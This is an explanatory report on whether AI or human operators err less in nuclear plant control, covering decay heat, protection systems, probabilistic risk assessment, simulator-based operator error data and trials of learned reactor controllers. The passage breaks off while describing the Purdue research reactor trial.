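# AI error and human error in nuclear plants and other critical infrastructure, and how much autonomy to allow

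## How a nuclear plant is controlled and where AI could enter

A nuclear power plant makes electricity from the heat of splitting atoms. Automatic equipment does part of the work of running it, and a crew of licensed operators and a supervisor does the rest from a control room, following written procedures. In the past few years, utilities, laboratories and regulators have begun asking whether artificial intelligence could take on some of the crew's work. The answer depends largely on whether AI would make fewer or less dangerous mistakes than the crew in routine work, in emergencies and under attack. Aviation, driving and the electricity grid face the same question, and in some respects they have more experience with it.

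### Why the fuel needs cooling after shutdown

In a reactor's core, uranium nuclei absorb neutrons and split, releasing heat and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them into the core slows this chain reaction and withdrawing them speeds it up. Pumps push water through the core to carry away the heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine.

Dropping all the rods into the core stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the core keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70 megawatts immediately after shutdown. Decay heat may fall to about 2% of the earlier power within an hour and 1% within a day, and then it declines much more slowly, over weeks and months. The nuclear engineer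 Nick Touran (2011) points out that 1% is still 30 megawatts in a large plant. That is enough to boil away about 13 kilograms of water a second.

If nothing replaces the water that cools a reactor's fuel, the fuel eventually becomes uncovered, overheats and melts, and radioactive material can escape. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled the emergency generators that the cooling pumps relied on, and three cores melted over the following days. Much of reactor safety therefore consists of keeping the fuel covered with water after the reactor shuts down, for anywhere from minutes to weeks.

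### Feedback controllers, the protection system and the crew

In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's Halden project in Norway presents plant control as a loop that widens in stages. He defines the control loop as every function that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including the human operators.

At the centre are ordinary feedback controllers. Bye's example is a controller that holds the water in a tank at a set level. The usual design, a PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative), calculates the error *e*, the target level minus the measured one, and sets the inlet valve accordingly:

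valve opening = normal opening + *K*p × *e* + *K*i × (sum of *e* over time) + *K*d × (rate of change of *e*)

Suppose a half-open valve lets in as much water as leaves the tank, and then the outflow rises until the valve must be 60% open to match it. The level starts to drop. With only the proportional term, set to add one percentage point of opening for each centimetre of shortfall, the level would settle ten centimetres low, because only a ten-centimetre error produces the extra ten points. The integral term removes that error by opening the valve further for as long as any shortfall remains. The derivative term responds to the speed of the change and damps overshoot. Engineers choose the three constants, and anyone can calculate in advance what the controller will do with a given series of readings.

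A protection system separate from these controllers automatically shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a limit. Review guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, treats the shutdown part as a single chain from the sensors to the devices that release the control rods. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, four independent channels measure the same quantity, such as pressure. If any two readings cross the limit, the logic cuts the current to the mechanisms that grip the rods, without any decision by the operators, and the rods fall under their own weight.

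In the US, General Design Criterion 20, which NRC (2013) guidance cites, requires the protection system to act automatically so that foreseeable disturbances do not push the fuel past its design limits. Another rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires pressurised-water reactors to have additional equipment, of a different design, that starts emergency feedwater automatically if the shutdown fails. Bye notes that the industry has been sceptical even of conventional digital electronics in protection systems, and concludes that it does not seem ready for AI there. AI would also save little time, since comparing a reading with a limit takes a fraction of a second.

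The crew is the outermost part of the control loop. Operators see the plant through displays and alarms, and one fault can set off so many alarms that the important ones get lost, a problem that process industries have had for decades. Bye writes that experienced operators often read the alarms as a pattern to get an overview of the plant's state. After an automatic shutdown, the supervisor leads the crew through the emergency procedures. The operators confirm that the rods are in, that the safety equipment has electrical power and that the cooling pumps are running. In many American plants, each step lists the expected result and, in a second column, what to do if that result does not appear. The first steps rely on symptoms such as falling pressure, so a crew can start before it knows what has broken.

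When a steam generator tube ruptures, the crew still has much to do after the automatic systems respond. These tubes separate radioactive reactor water from the clean water that becomes steam. If one breaks, the protection system can shut down the reactor and start injecting water. The crew must still work out which steam generator is leaking, isolate it, and lower the reactor's temperature and pressure until the leak stops. It must also cut back the automatic injection, because the added water keeps the leak going. These steps take tens of minutes. The fastest safety actions are already automatic, so the case for AI in the control room rests mostly on slower work like this, which involves diagnosis, planning and step-by-step control.

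### Three kinds of machine control

"AI" covers technologies with different weaknesses, and all of them differ from the automation that plants already have. Engineers write the rules for conventional automation, such as the tank controller and the protection system. It can fail because a part breaks or an engineer wrote the wrong rule, but reviewers can read the rule.

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation. Bye describes one from the chemical industry that controlled the level of a tank when a PID controller could not, and says it worked perfectly once trained. Before using such a program in a nuclear plant, Bye would want it limited to taking in a few measurements and issuing a few commands. Testers could then check it for its one intended use, and back-up safety systems would deal with the consequences if it still failed.

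A language-model agent is a large language model that reads plant data and procedures and issues advice or commands. Bye is much warier of these agents than of learned controllers. A learned controller can, to some extent, be shown to give the same output for the same input, whereas a language model may hallucinate, producing a fluent statement with no basis in fact. Bye says that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

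Engineers can switch off most of the randomness in a language model, so the range of inputs distinguishes it from a learned controller more than repeatability does. Testers can sweep through combinations of the few numbers a tank controller takes, but a language model accepts any text, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The 94% is Bye's illustration, not a measurement of any model. One in a million is a standard for safety equipment, and no crew interprets an alarm panel that reliably, so a fairer standard for an AI adviser is the human error probability, the number of errors on a task divided by the number of attempts.

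### Where AI could attach to the control loop

Bye's diagram marks the places where AI could join the plant, some inside the control loop and some outside it.

| Place | What AI might do there | What lies between its output and the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback controller | Hold a level or another plant variable | Limits on its commands, then the protection system |
| Alarm display | Filter alarms during a disturbance | The crew's own reading of the alarms |
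| Diagnosis and procedures | Suggest causes, propose or carry out steps | The crew, unless the steps run automatically |
| Direct route around the control room | Run the plant without the crew | The protection system, and any power the crew keeps to interrupt |
| Maintenance and design | Monitor equipment condition, optimise designs | Engineers, who have time to check |
| Review of past events | Search and sort reports | Engineers and other experts |
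| Cybersecurity centre | Detect attacks | Only a weak link to the control room |

The work in the last three rows is outside the loop and more lightly regulated, but it still affects safety because a maintenance error can go unnoticed until an accident exposes it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, closed valves that should have been open kept emergency feedwater from reaching the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the accident. An AI tool that gives a maintenance engineer bad advice could cause the same kind of hidden error.

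A tool can also move from one row to another without any change to its software. A program that searches old event reports for an engineer is outside the loop. Bye argues that if an operator consults it during a disturbance, it becomes an advisory system inside the loop, and regulators should treat it as one. For this reason, Bye says designers should first fix the operating envelope, the range of plant states and commands within which a controller may act, and then set requirements for the technology according to the risk. Bye rejects the slogan that AI "redefines operational boundaries".

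### Risk in three questions

The nuclear industry measures that risk with probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates accident frequency from the probabilities of equipment failures and human errors. The NRC dates the method's first full-scope use to the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975. Analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* traces this three-part definition of risk to Kaplan and Garrick in 1981 and writes it as a set of triplets, *R* = {(*S*i, *L*i, *X*i)}, in which each scenario *S* has a likelihood *L* and a consequence *X*.

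According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often it happens. An event tree then branches according to whether each safety system works and what the crew does. For each system, a fault tree shows the combinations of failures that would disable it, such as the failure of both a pump and a valve. Analysts multiply the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along a path through the event tree to get the frequency of one accident sequence. They then add the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core to get the core damage frequency.

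This example uses invented numbers to show where people enter the risk calculation. The pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency pumps fail to start once in 1,000 demands. If the pumps do start, the crew fails one time in 100 to switch them to a second source of water when the first runs out.

- Pumps fail: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million per year.
- Pumps start, crew fails: 1/1,000 × 1/100 = about 10 in a million per year.

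The total is about 11 in a million, and the crew's task accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Halving the human error probability would nearly halve the core damage frequency, while a flawless pump would hardly change it. In a plant where the switch is automatic, pump failure could matter more than human error, so how much AI could help depends on which sequences dominate at a given plant.

A Level 1 assessment estimates core damage frequency. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes two further levels, which estimate how often radioactive material would leave the plant and what harm it would do to people and land. Uncertainty grows at each level, and analysts report a range of values for each outcome.

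AI could make the result of such a calculation better or worse. It might lower the probability of human error, but it also brings its own failures, and a fault in a model shared by many plants could affect them all at once. Bye expects existing methods for analysing human reliability to carry over, because they start from the person's role rather than the technology, and doubts that AI will add new kinds of failure beyond those of automation. That seems too optimistic for language models, which can fail in a new way by giving the crew a persuasive but wrong explanation of what is happening.

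### What AI does in plants in late 2026

American plants already commonly use AI, mostly to search documents. In 2024 Diablo Canyon in California became the first US nuclear plant to use generative AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. The supplier, the startup Atomic Canyon, later built the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for the whole industry. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, lists the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as its sponsor and the Electric Power Research Institute as project manager.

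The virtual assistant NIVA became available across the US fleet in August 2026, after a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two tools, one that answers plain-language questions from regulations, standards and technical reports, and one that finds relevant past events. Their search models were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC records. Nuclear Engineering International reports that answers include citations so that staff can check them against the originals. Neither outlet gives an error rate from the pilot, so it is unclear how often the answers need correcting. Austin's slides from March label every screenshot as unverified output.

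Nearly all of the 94 US reactors received an offer to adopt AI during 2026, and most of the offers were accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article says the language models from Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Other uses are also indirect. The agendas of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* include talks on visual inspection, the arrangement of fuel in the core and the paperwork for licence renewals. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding AI to the simulators that operators train on.

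AI may soon move closer to the control room, from searching documents to diagnosing faults. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA and planned to begin a pilot before the end of 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the tool will suggest which equipment may have failed and guide plant staff through the problem step by step, and engineers will check the cited records before acting. People would still carry out every action. Direct control by AI has so far been limited to experiments. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes one at Purdue University's low-power research reactor, in which a learned controller adjusted the power while the reactor's own safety systems could still override it.

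## How often trained operators make mistakes

Licensed operators get some tasks wrong less than once in a thousand attempts and others about once in twenty. These figures come mostly from crews training in simulators that copy their own control rooms, and they are the closest thing to a standard that AI would have to beat. The largest gap in the data is in diagnosis, which AI assistants are now moving towards.

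### Omissions, commissions and attempts

A human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of attempts, and the number of attempts is harder to find. A plant may write a report when an operator closes the wrong valve, but nobody reports the hundreds of times that operators closed the right one.

Analysts divide errors into two kinds. An operator makes an error of omission by leaving out a required action, such as closing a valve. Errors of commission are wrong actions, such as closing the wrong valve, turning a control the wrong way or setting it to the wrong value. An omission leaves the plant as it was, so a later step or an automatic system may make up for it. An error of commission changes the plant, sometimes by disabling working equipment, and the crew may not realise it.

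### Swain's handbook

Human reliability analysis is the practice of predicting such errors and estimating how likely they are. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces it to a 1962 symposium where Alan Swain presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). In the 1960s, Swain's group at Sandia Laboratories collected error data mainly to make the assembly of nuclear weapons more reliable. He applied the method to nuclear power in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), finalized in 1983, describes the method at length.

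An analyst using THERP breaks a job into steps and looks up a basic error probability for each one in the handbook's tables. The analyst raises or lowers it for performance shaping factors such as time pressure, stress or badly labelled switches, then adjusts for dependence, the tendency of one error to make another more likely. If two steps are highly dependent and the first has failed, the second fails with probability (1 + *p*)/2, where *p* is its error probability on its own. A step that normally fails once in 100 attempts would then fail about half the time. Finally, the analyst allows for the chance that someone notices the error and corrects it.

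The tables rested largely on judgment. Swain and Guttmann drew on nuclear plants, simulators, factories, military work, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks and the opinions of experts. They described the probabilities as "derived from related performance measures and experience", and thought them good enough for comparing procedures or equipment layouts within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants. According to Boring, typical error probabilities for skilled actions run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Swain told Boring that the tables "were not written in stone", and that he was disappointed nobody had done the research to replace them with harder data.

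Other researchers produced more methods instead. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, count about fifty worldwide. They write that many lacked strong data behind them, and that the resulting uncertainty has sometimes been large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. In one early check, the NRC counted 45 failures in 4,071 critical tasks on the examinations that American operators take to keep their licences. That is a rate of 1.1%, close to the upper end of the range Boring gives.

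### Two databases from simulator training

The NRC first tried to get better estimates of operator error rates from reports of real events. Its analysts spent about a month on each event and had covered about 20 when the work stopped in 2011, according to *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018). The reports explained in detail why operators had made mistakes, but the analysts could not calculate an error rate without a count of successes under the same conditions.

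Simulator training supplies both counts, because every crew at a plant faces the same prepared faults. The NRC therefore worked with a plant's instructors to build SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), which the plant began using in 2012. Instructors list what a crew should do in each scenario and describe the conditions, such as workload and available time. After the session, plant staff record how well the crew did each item. For a ruptured steam generator tube with a valve stuck open, the list has 14 items, from reporting the alarms to stopping the emergency injection. By 2018 the database held about 25,000 results.

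How often crews make mistakes depends heavily on the conditions. In *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database*, Azarm, Kim and colleagues (2018) looked for conditions that made crews more likely to fail when operating equipment. In cases with none of the main adverse conditions, crews received an unsatisfactory rating 14 times in 1,970, or 0.7%. When the situation was non-standard and the crew could not undo the action, they received one 13 times in 96, or 14%. They received none on the 178 non-standard actions they could undo, though they may have made mistakes and fixed them before anyone judged the result.

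The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute built its own database, HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction), and relied on outside reviewers instead of instructors. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes how specialists review videos and computer logs of training sessions and split the crew's work into very small tasks. "Verify valve A has opened" becomes two tasks, because the supervisor has to ask for the check and an operator has to make it. SACADA records whether a crew met a training objective, which may take several steps, while HuREX records whether someone got one small step right. An error rate from one database therefore cannot be converted directly into an error rate for the other.

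### What the Korean records show

*Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reports HuREX results from 165 training records made between 2017 and 2019. The crews worked in a simulator of the APR-1400, a Korean pressurised-water reactor with a fully digital control room. Each operator has a workstation with four or five screens, controls equipment on screen and follows procedures on a computer.

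The records cover 20 scenarios. Eight, with 58 runs, are abnormal events such as a leak in the turbine's hydraulic system or a failed valve. The other twelve, with 107 runs, are accidents: six kinds of coolant leak, four versions of the steam generator tube rupture, a loss of all AC power and a loss of all feedwater. Instructors made some of them harder by adding a second fault, such as a failure of the computerised procedures.

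Reviewers sorted the crews' work into 22 types of task and counted attempts and errors for each. The table gives the main ones.

| Task | Control room | Attempts | Omissions | Commissions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the state of an indicator | Digital | 9,572 | 0 | 19 | 0.2% |
| Compare a reading with a limit | Digital | 6,930 | 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Judge a trend | Digital | 2,121 | 0 | 4 | 0.2% |
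| Operate a simple switch or valve | Digital | 2,762 | 34 | 3 | 1.3% |
| Set a control to a chosen value | Digital | 87 | 4 | 0 | 4.6% |
| Control a changing process | Digital | 556 | 20 | 9 | 5.2% |
| Notify or ask other staff | Digital | 366 | 7 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Identify the plant's overall status | Digital | 197 | 0 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Diagnose the fault | Digital | 12 | 0 | 0 | Too few to say |
| Order a colleague to check something | Analogue | 2,885 | 10 | 4 | 0.5% |
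| Order a colleague to operate equipment | Analogue | 830 | 40 | 13 | 6.4% |
| Move to another step of the procedure | Analogue | 71 | 4 | 0 | 5.6% |

Operators made errors about seven times as often when operating switches as when checking indicators. Of the 37 switch errors, 34 were omissions, while all 19 indicator errors were commissions. One possible reason is that a supervisor who asks for a reading waits to hear it, whereas an operator can acknowledge an order to close a valve and then forget to do it. The highest error rates in the digital rows are for tasks that need continued attention, such as cooling the reactor down with bypass valves.

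The last three rows come from older control rooms with analogue instruments and paper procedures. Park and colleagues used analogue data for all six kinds of planning and instruction because they were comparing the results with an experiment that used paper procedures. They list 146 planning and instruction errors from digital rooms but not the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell whether computerised procedures make supervisors more reliable.

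An AI system that reads indicators would have to make fewer than one error in 500 to match the operators, while one that controls a changing process could make one error in 25 and still do slightly better than they did. Much of the possible improvement may not need AI, because most of the switch errors were forgotten steps, which a conventional program working through a list would not skip.

Across all 31,962 tasks, the reviewers also found no case of an operator moving equipment without instruction or authorisation, and an AI controller would have to match that record.

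### How often crews correct their errors

An error matters less if someone notices it in time. The recovery failure probability is the share of errors that nobody notices and corrects:

recovery failure probability = 1 − (errors corrected ÷ errors made)

Park and colleagues give the number of corrections for both kinds of control room.

| Activity | Uncorrected, analogue | Uncorrected, digital |
|---|---|---|
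| Gathering information | 11 of 17 (65%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Interpreting the situation | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 1 |
| Planning and giving instructions | 60 of 83 (72%) | 106 of 146 (73%) |
| Execution, such as operating switches | 11 of 20 (55%) | 67 of 77 (87%) |

In digital control rooms, crews caught more than half of the errors in gathering information but only about one in eight of the errors in execution. Park and colleagues suggest that the large shared display helps people catch a wrong reading, while the extra work of finding and arranging screens makes execution errors harder to catch. It may also be harder to see what a colleague is doing on a workstation than a hand on the wrong switch. The difference between digital and analogue rooms in execution errors is too large to be easily explained by chance, but the plants and crews also differed. The difference in information gathering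 is based on a total of 44 errors and could be due to chance.

An experiment at Idaho National Laboratory gives some idea of how much colleagues help correct errors. In it, 36 licensed operators and 36 students worked alone on simplified simulators. On the more complicated of the two simulators, the licensed operators left 11 of 12 information errors uncorrected, compared with 12 of 27 for full crews in the Korean digital control rooms. They also left 8 of 9 execution errors uncorrected, about the same share as the full crews. Colleagues therefore seem to help correct information errors but do little to correct execution errors, although the numbers for operators working alone are very small. The students made 82 errors on the same simulator and corrected none.

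The licensed operators corrected only three errors on that simulator. In each case they noticed something was wrong only when the procedure brought them back to the same task or a related one. Repeating important checks in a procedure may therefore catch more errors than telling operators to be careful.

Risk analysts usually count on more than the crew's own alertness to catch errors. The Korean institute's method for turning HuREX data into probabilities, which Kim and colleagues describe, allows for seven ways of recovering from an error. The probability that recovery fails is 0.5 for a later procedure step that verifies the result, 0.14 for a full recheck once the plant is stable, and 0.05 for the arrival of a new shift. Only the figures for operators checking themselves and each other, which run from 0.5 to 0.9, come from the simulator records. The institute took most of the others from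 rules about dependence, and they match Swain's judgments in the handbook of about 1/2, 1/7 and 1/20 for high, moderate and low dependence.

### From one switch to a whole task

Park and colleagues estimate a 0.0136 probability of error each time a crew operates a switch in the digital control room. This is slightly higher than the raw rate of 37 errors in 2,762 attempts because their statistical method in effect adds half an error to the number of errors and one to the number of attempts. Without that adjustment, a task with no recorded errors would have an estimated error probability of zero.

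The chance of at least one error is one minus the chance that every operation goes right. For steps with error probabilities *p*1, *p*2 and so on up to *p*n:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *p*1) × (1 − *p*2) × … × (1 − *p*n)

The probability of at least one error in ten steps, at 0.0136 per step, is 1 − (1 − 0.0136)^10 = 0.128, or about 13%. Multiplying 0.0136 by the recovery failure probability of 0.87 gives 0.0118, the probability per step of an error that nobody corrects. The probability of at least one such error in ten steps is 1 − (1 − 0.0118)^10 = 0.112, or about 11%.

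The chance of an accident is far lower, because the ten operations may be needed only after a rare event, many of them may not affect the outcome, and other equipment may do the job if an operation fails. Kim and colleagues count only critical tasks, those that must succeed for the crew to reach its goal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the event happens once in 100 years of operation, that one uncorrected error in ten concerns a critical task, and that the back-up equipment fails one time in 100. The frequency of an accident by this route is then 0.01 × 0.11 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in a million per year.

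The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, so that an error on one switch doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. Real errors tend to cluster. An operator who loses the place in a procedure may skip three steps together, and a tired crew is more likely to make mistakes on every step. If the error rate per switch stays the same, clustering leaves more runs with no errors, but the runs that do have errors contain more of them on average.

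Dependence between errors matters most where a plant has two valves and needs only one. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting both wrong is 0.0136 × 0.0136, or about 1 in 5,400. With high dependence, the handbook's formula gives 0.0136 × (1 + 0.0136)/2, or about 1 in 145. Dependence can remove most of the benefit of a second valve, even though it makes an error-free run more likely. Comparing AI with a crew would require measuring how their errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

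Kim and colleagues use a real case called feed and bleed to show how much the estimated chance of failure can depend on the analyst. If a plant loses all the feedwater to its steam generators, the crew can still cool the reactor by pumping water into it and opening valves to let the heated coolant out. Three analyses of SACADA data put the chance that a crew would fail at 1.9%, 3.9% and 6.1%. Azarm and colleagues produced the 3.9% figure by splitting the task into eleven parts.

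The other two analyses split it into the same three parts and still disagreed about where the danger lay.

| Part of the task | Chang's estimate | Nelson's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that cooling has been lost | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Deciding what to do | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Carrying it out | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Whole task | 1.9% | 6.1% |

Chang pooled results from similar conditions, while Nelson's team used only results from identical ones, which left fewer cases to count. Their totals differ by a factor of three, which is tolerable in this field. Their disagreement about what makes up those totals is more serious for anyone deciding where to use AI, because a perfect AI monitor would remove about two-thirds of the failures by Chang's estimate and about one-twentieth by Nelson's.

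### How far to trust the numbers

Crews in a simulator know something is about to go wrong, which probably makes them quicker to notice it than they would be during an uneventful night shift. They also know nobody can get hurt, so they don't face the stress of a real emergency, which could raise their error rates. Chang and Franklin write that analysts have to adjust simulator results for differences in stress, crew make-up and what counts as success. The biases run in both directions, so it is hard to say whether the published rates are too high or too low.

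The records also leave out much of what people do at a plant. All 20 Korean scenarios begin with a fault or an external event, so they provide little data on routine operation. As of 2018, SACADA covered neither real events nor work outside the control room. Neither database would include maintenance errors like the one that may have left the valves closed at Three Mile Island. Kim and colleagues add that HuREX rates apply to plants with the same procedures and control-room equipment, and that analysts elsewhere would have to account for the differences.

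Many of the recorded errors would do no harm. HuREX reviewers first mark every departure from procedures or normal practice, then pick out the actions that could affect safety directly or indirectly. That second group still includes calls to other departments, such as asking the plant's chemists for routine samples. Operators forgot seven of 366 such notifications and requests. Anyone comparing an AI system with these crews would have to count the AI's mistakes by the same rules, including the trivial ones, or the crews would look worse than they are.

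The data are weakest for diagnosis. The reviewers counted only 12 diagnoses in 165 runs, probably because the procedures break most of the work into step-by-step readings and comparisons, which count as other tasks. The crews got all 12 right, but crews that misdiagnosed one fault in ten would still have a 28% chance of doing the same. Park and colleagues estimate the error probability at 3.8%, with a 90% interval from 0.016% to 14.5%.

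In the single-operator experiment, licensed operators made no errors in 17 diagnoses and none in 30 attempts to identify the plant's overall status. The students made one error in 20 diagnoses but got the overall status wrong nine times in 30, so training clearly helps. These records contain too little data to show whether an AI assistant that diagnosed 95% of faults correctly would be better or worse than a licensed crew.

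## How AI controllers perform and how they fail

Researchers have trained AI systems to follow changes in electricity demand, start up a simulated plant and move a rod in a small working reactor. Learned controllers beat conventional ones in some of these tests and lost in others. Nearly all the tests took place in simulators, and there appears to be no published trial in which an AI system and a licensed crew ran the same scenarios. The evidence is better on how AI controllers fail, because several failures occurred in the experiments.

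### Learning to turn a control drum

Most learned controllers for reactors are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to one narrow task, raising and lowering a small reactor's power to match demand.

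The reactor is the Holos-Quad, a 22-megawatt design that fits in a shipping container. Eight drums around the core regulate its power. According to the University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control*, one side of each drum carries boron carbide, which absorbs neutrons. Turning that side towards the core lowers the power, and turning it away raises the power.

The effect of a turn depends on where the drum already is. If θ is the angle from the fully inward position, then

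reactivity added by a drum = (maximum ÷ 2) × (1 − cos θ)

Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is from holding steady, and a positive value means power is growing. By this formula, turning a drum by one degree has twice the effect at 90 degrees as at 30.

During training, the controller and the simulator repeat four steps for every second of simulated time:

1. The controller receives an observation of four numbers: the measured power, the measured power one second earlier, the target for the next second and the drum angle.
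2. A neural network turns those numbers into an action, which is a drum speed of up to half a degree per second in either direction. In the simplest version, all eight drums turn together.
3. The simulator calculates the power one second later.
4. The controller receives a reward of 2 − |power − target|, with both measured as a percentage of full power.

As an invented example, suppose the power is 80% and the next target is 79%. If the drums turn inward and the power falls to 79.3%, the reward is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. If they turn outward and the power rises to 80.4%, the reward is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. Training stops any run in which the power is more than five points from the target, and a stopped run earns no further reward. The constant 2 therefore favors keeping the run going.

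At first the network's actions are close to random. The network also predicts the remaining reward, and when an action turns out better than predicted, training makes that action more likely in similar situations. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits the size of each adjustment so that one lucky run cannot undo what the network learned from earlier ones.

Tunkle and colleagues trained the controller on a single 200-second exercise, in which the target drops from 100% to 55% and then climbs to 80%. The controller performed best after 1.2 million simulated seconds of training, or about two weeks of reactor time, and got worse with further training.

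### How it compared with a conventional controller

The researchers tuned a PID controller on the same exercise and then ran both controllers on three new exercises. The table gives each controller's average distance from the target, in percentage points of full power.

| Test | Length | PID controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper changes in power | 200 seconds | 0.37 | 0.15 |
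| Power reduced to 30% | 200 seconds | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Mixture of slow and sharp changes | 20,000 seconds | 0.0064 | 0.26 |

The learned controller did better in both short tests, probably in part because its inputs included the drum angle. A PID controller with fixed constants sets the same drum speed for a given error at 30 degrees as at 90, although that speed affects the reactor differently at each angle.

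In the long test, the PID controller's average error was about 40 times smaller than the learned controller's. Over several hours, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, affects a reactor's power, and the drums have to keep turning slowly to compensate. The PID controller sets the speed of the drums, so they keep turning as long as any error remains. The learned controller had trained on 200-second runs, which are too short for xenon to matter, and it let a small error persist.

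Tunkle and colleagues consider an error within 1% acceptable, and both controllers met that standard on average. They also acknowledge that the sudden changes in demand that favoured the learned controller may be unrealistic. The long test is therefore probably a better guide to ordinary operation, but the University of Michigan's summary omits it and describes the learned method as outcompeting the industry standard.

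The learned controller also did better when the power readings were noisy. The researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of up to five points and ran each noise level 50 times. As the noise grew, the learned controller stayed closer to the target than the PID controller and moved the drums less.

Some of that advantage probably came from the PID controller's tuning. Its derivative term, which had a constant of 0.3, responds to the difference between successive readings. When the noise has a standard deviation of two points, successive readings typically differ by nearly three points through chance alone. The derivative term would turn that difference into a drum speed of about 0.85 degrees per second, well over the limit of 0.5. Engineers would normally filter such readings first, but the study did not include a filter. It also did not test a sensor that reads steadily too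 high or too low, an error that a noise filter cannot correct.

### Starting up a simulated plant

In *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor Based on Task Analysis*, Lee and Kim described a program that takes a simulated reactor from zero to full power. They presented the paper at PSAM 18, a 2026 conference on probabilistic safety assessment. They first sorted the steps of the procedure, then wrote if-then rules for those with a clear trigger, such as starting the turbine. They used a learned controller for only one step, boron dilution.

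Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons, so diluting it raises the power. Operators must judge how much to dilute it and when to slow the dilution. The learned controller chose from options such as cutting the boron concentration by five, two or one parts per million, or leaving it unchanged. Its input was a set of images showing recent trends in power, boron concentration, reactivity and startup rate (how fast the power is multiplying).

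The full run took about seven and three-quarter hours. Rule-based control withdrew the control rods in the first 20 minutes, the learned controller diluted the boron for the next 4 hours and 50 minutes, and rule-based control took over for the remainder. The learned controller controlled the reactor for most of the run, but only until it reached 8% of full power. The startup rate stayed below the limit of 0.5 decades per minute, so power never grew more than tenfold in two minutes.

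This division of labour matches two weak points in the Korean crew records. Crews forgot steps, which the rules handle, and they had trouble controlling changing processes such as boron dilution. However, the study describes a demonstration and gives no count of failures over many attempts, so it does not show that the program would do better than the crews.

Lee and Kim also tried two other ways of diluting the boron. A single if-then rule reached 8% sooner than the learned controller but overshot, and it deviated from the target 27 times as much. A version of the learned controller that received plain numbers instead of trend images never settled. The form of the input therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm.

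The if-then rule was a weaker comparison than a tuned conventional controller would have been. As described, it dilutes the boron whenever reactivity falls below a threshold and does not use the 8% target, so it is not surprising that it overshot. Lee and Kim call it a minimal baseline and acknowledge that a stable version would need more rules.

The same problem affects their test of a faulty sensor. They made the reactivity signal stick periodically, and the rule, which used no other signal, went badly off course. The learned controller had three other signals and was only slightly delayed. Plants usually deal with a stuck sensor by measuring important quantities with several sensors, but neither controller had these backups.

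### Moving a rod in a real reactor

The trial that Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2026 went further, because it changed the power of a working reactor, Purdue University's PUR-1, which is used for research and teaching. PUR-1's entire output would power about ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). It also needs no pumps to cool it, so a mistake there could do far less harm than one in a power plant.

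The team first used an ordinary digital control loop to calculate the rod movements, then added a reinforcement learning model, which ran inside a physics simulation of the reactor. The system linked computers in Idaho, a cloud service in Virginia and the reactor in Indiana. It sent commands to an auxiliary rod, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand.

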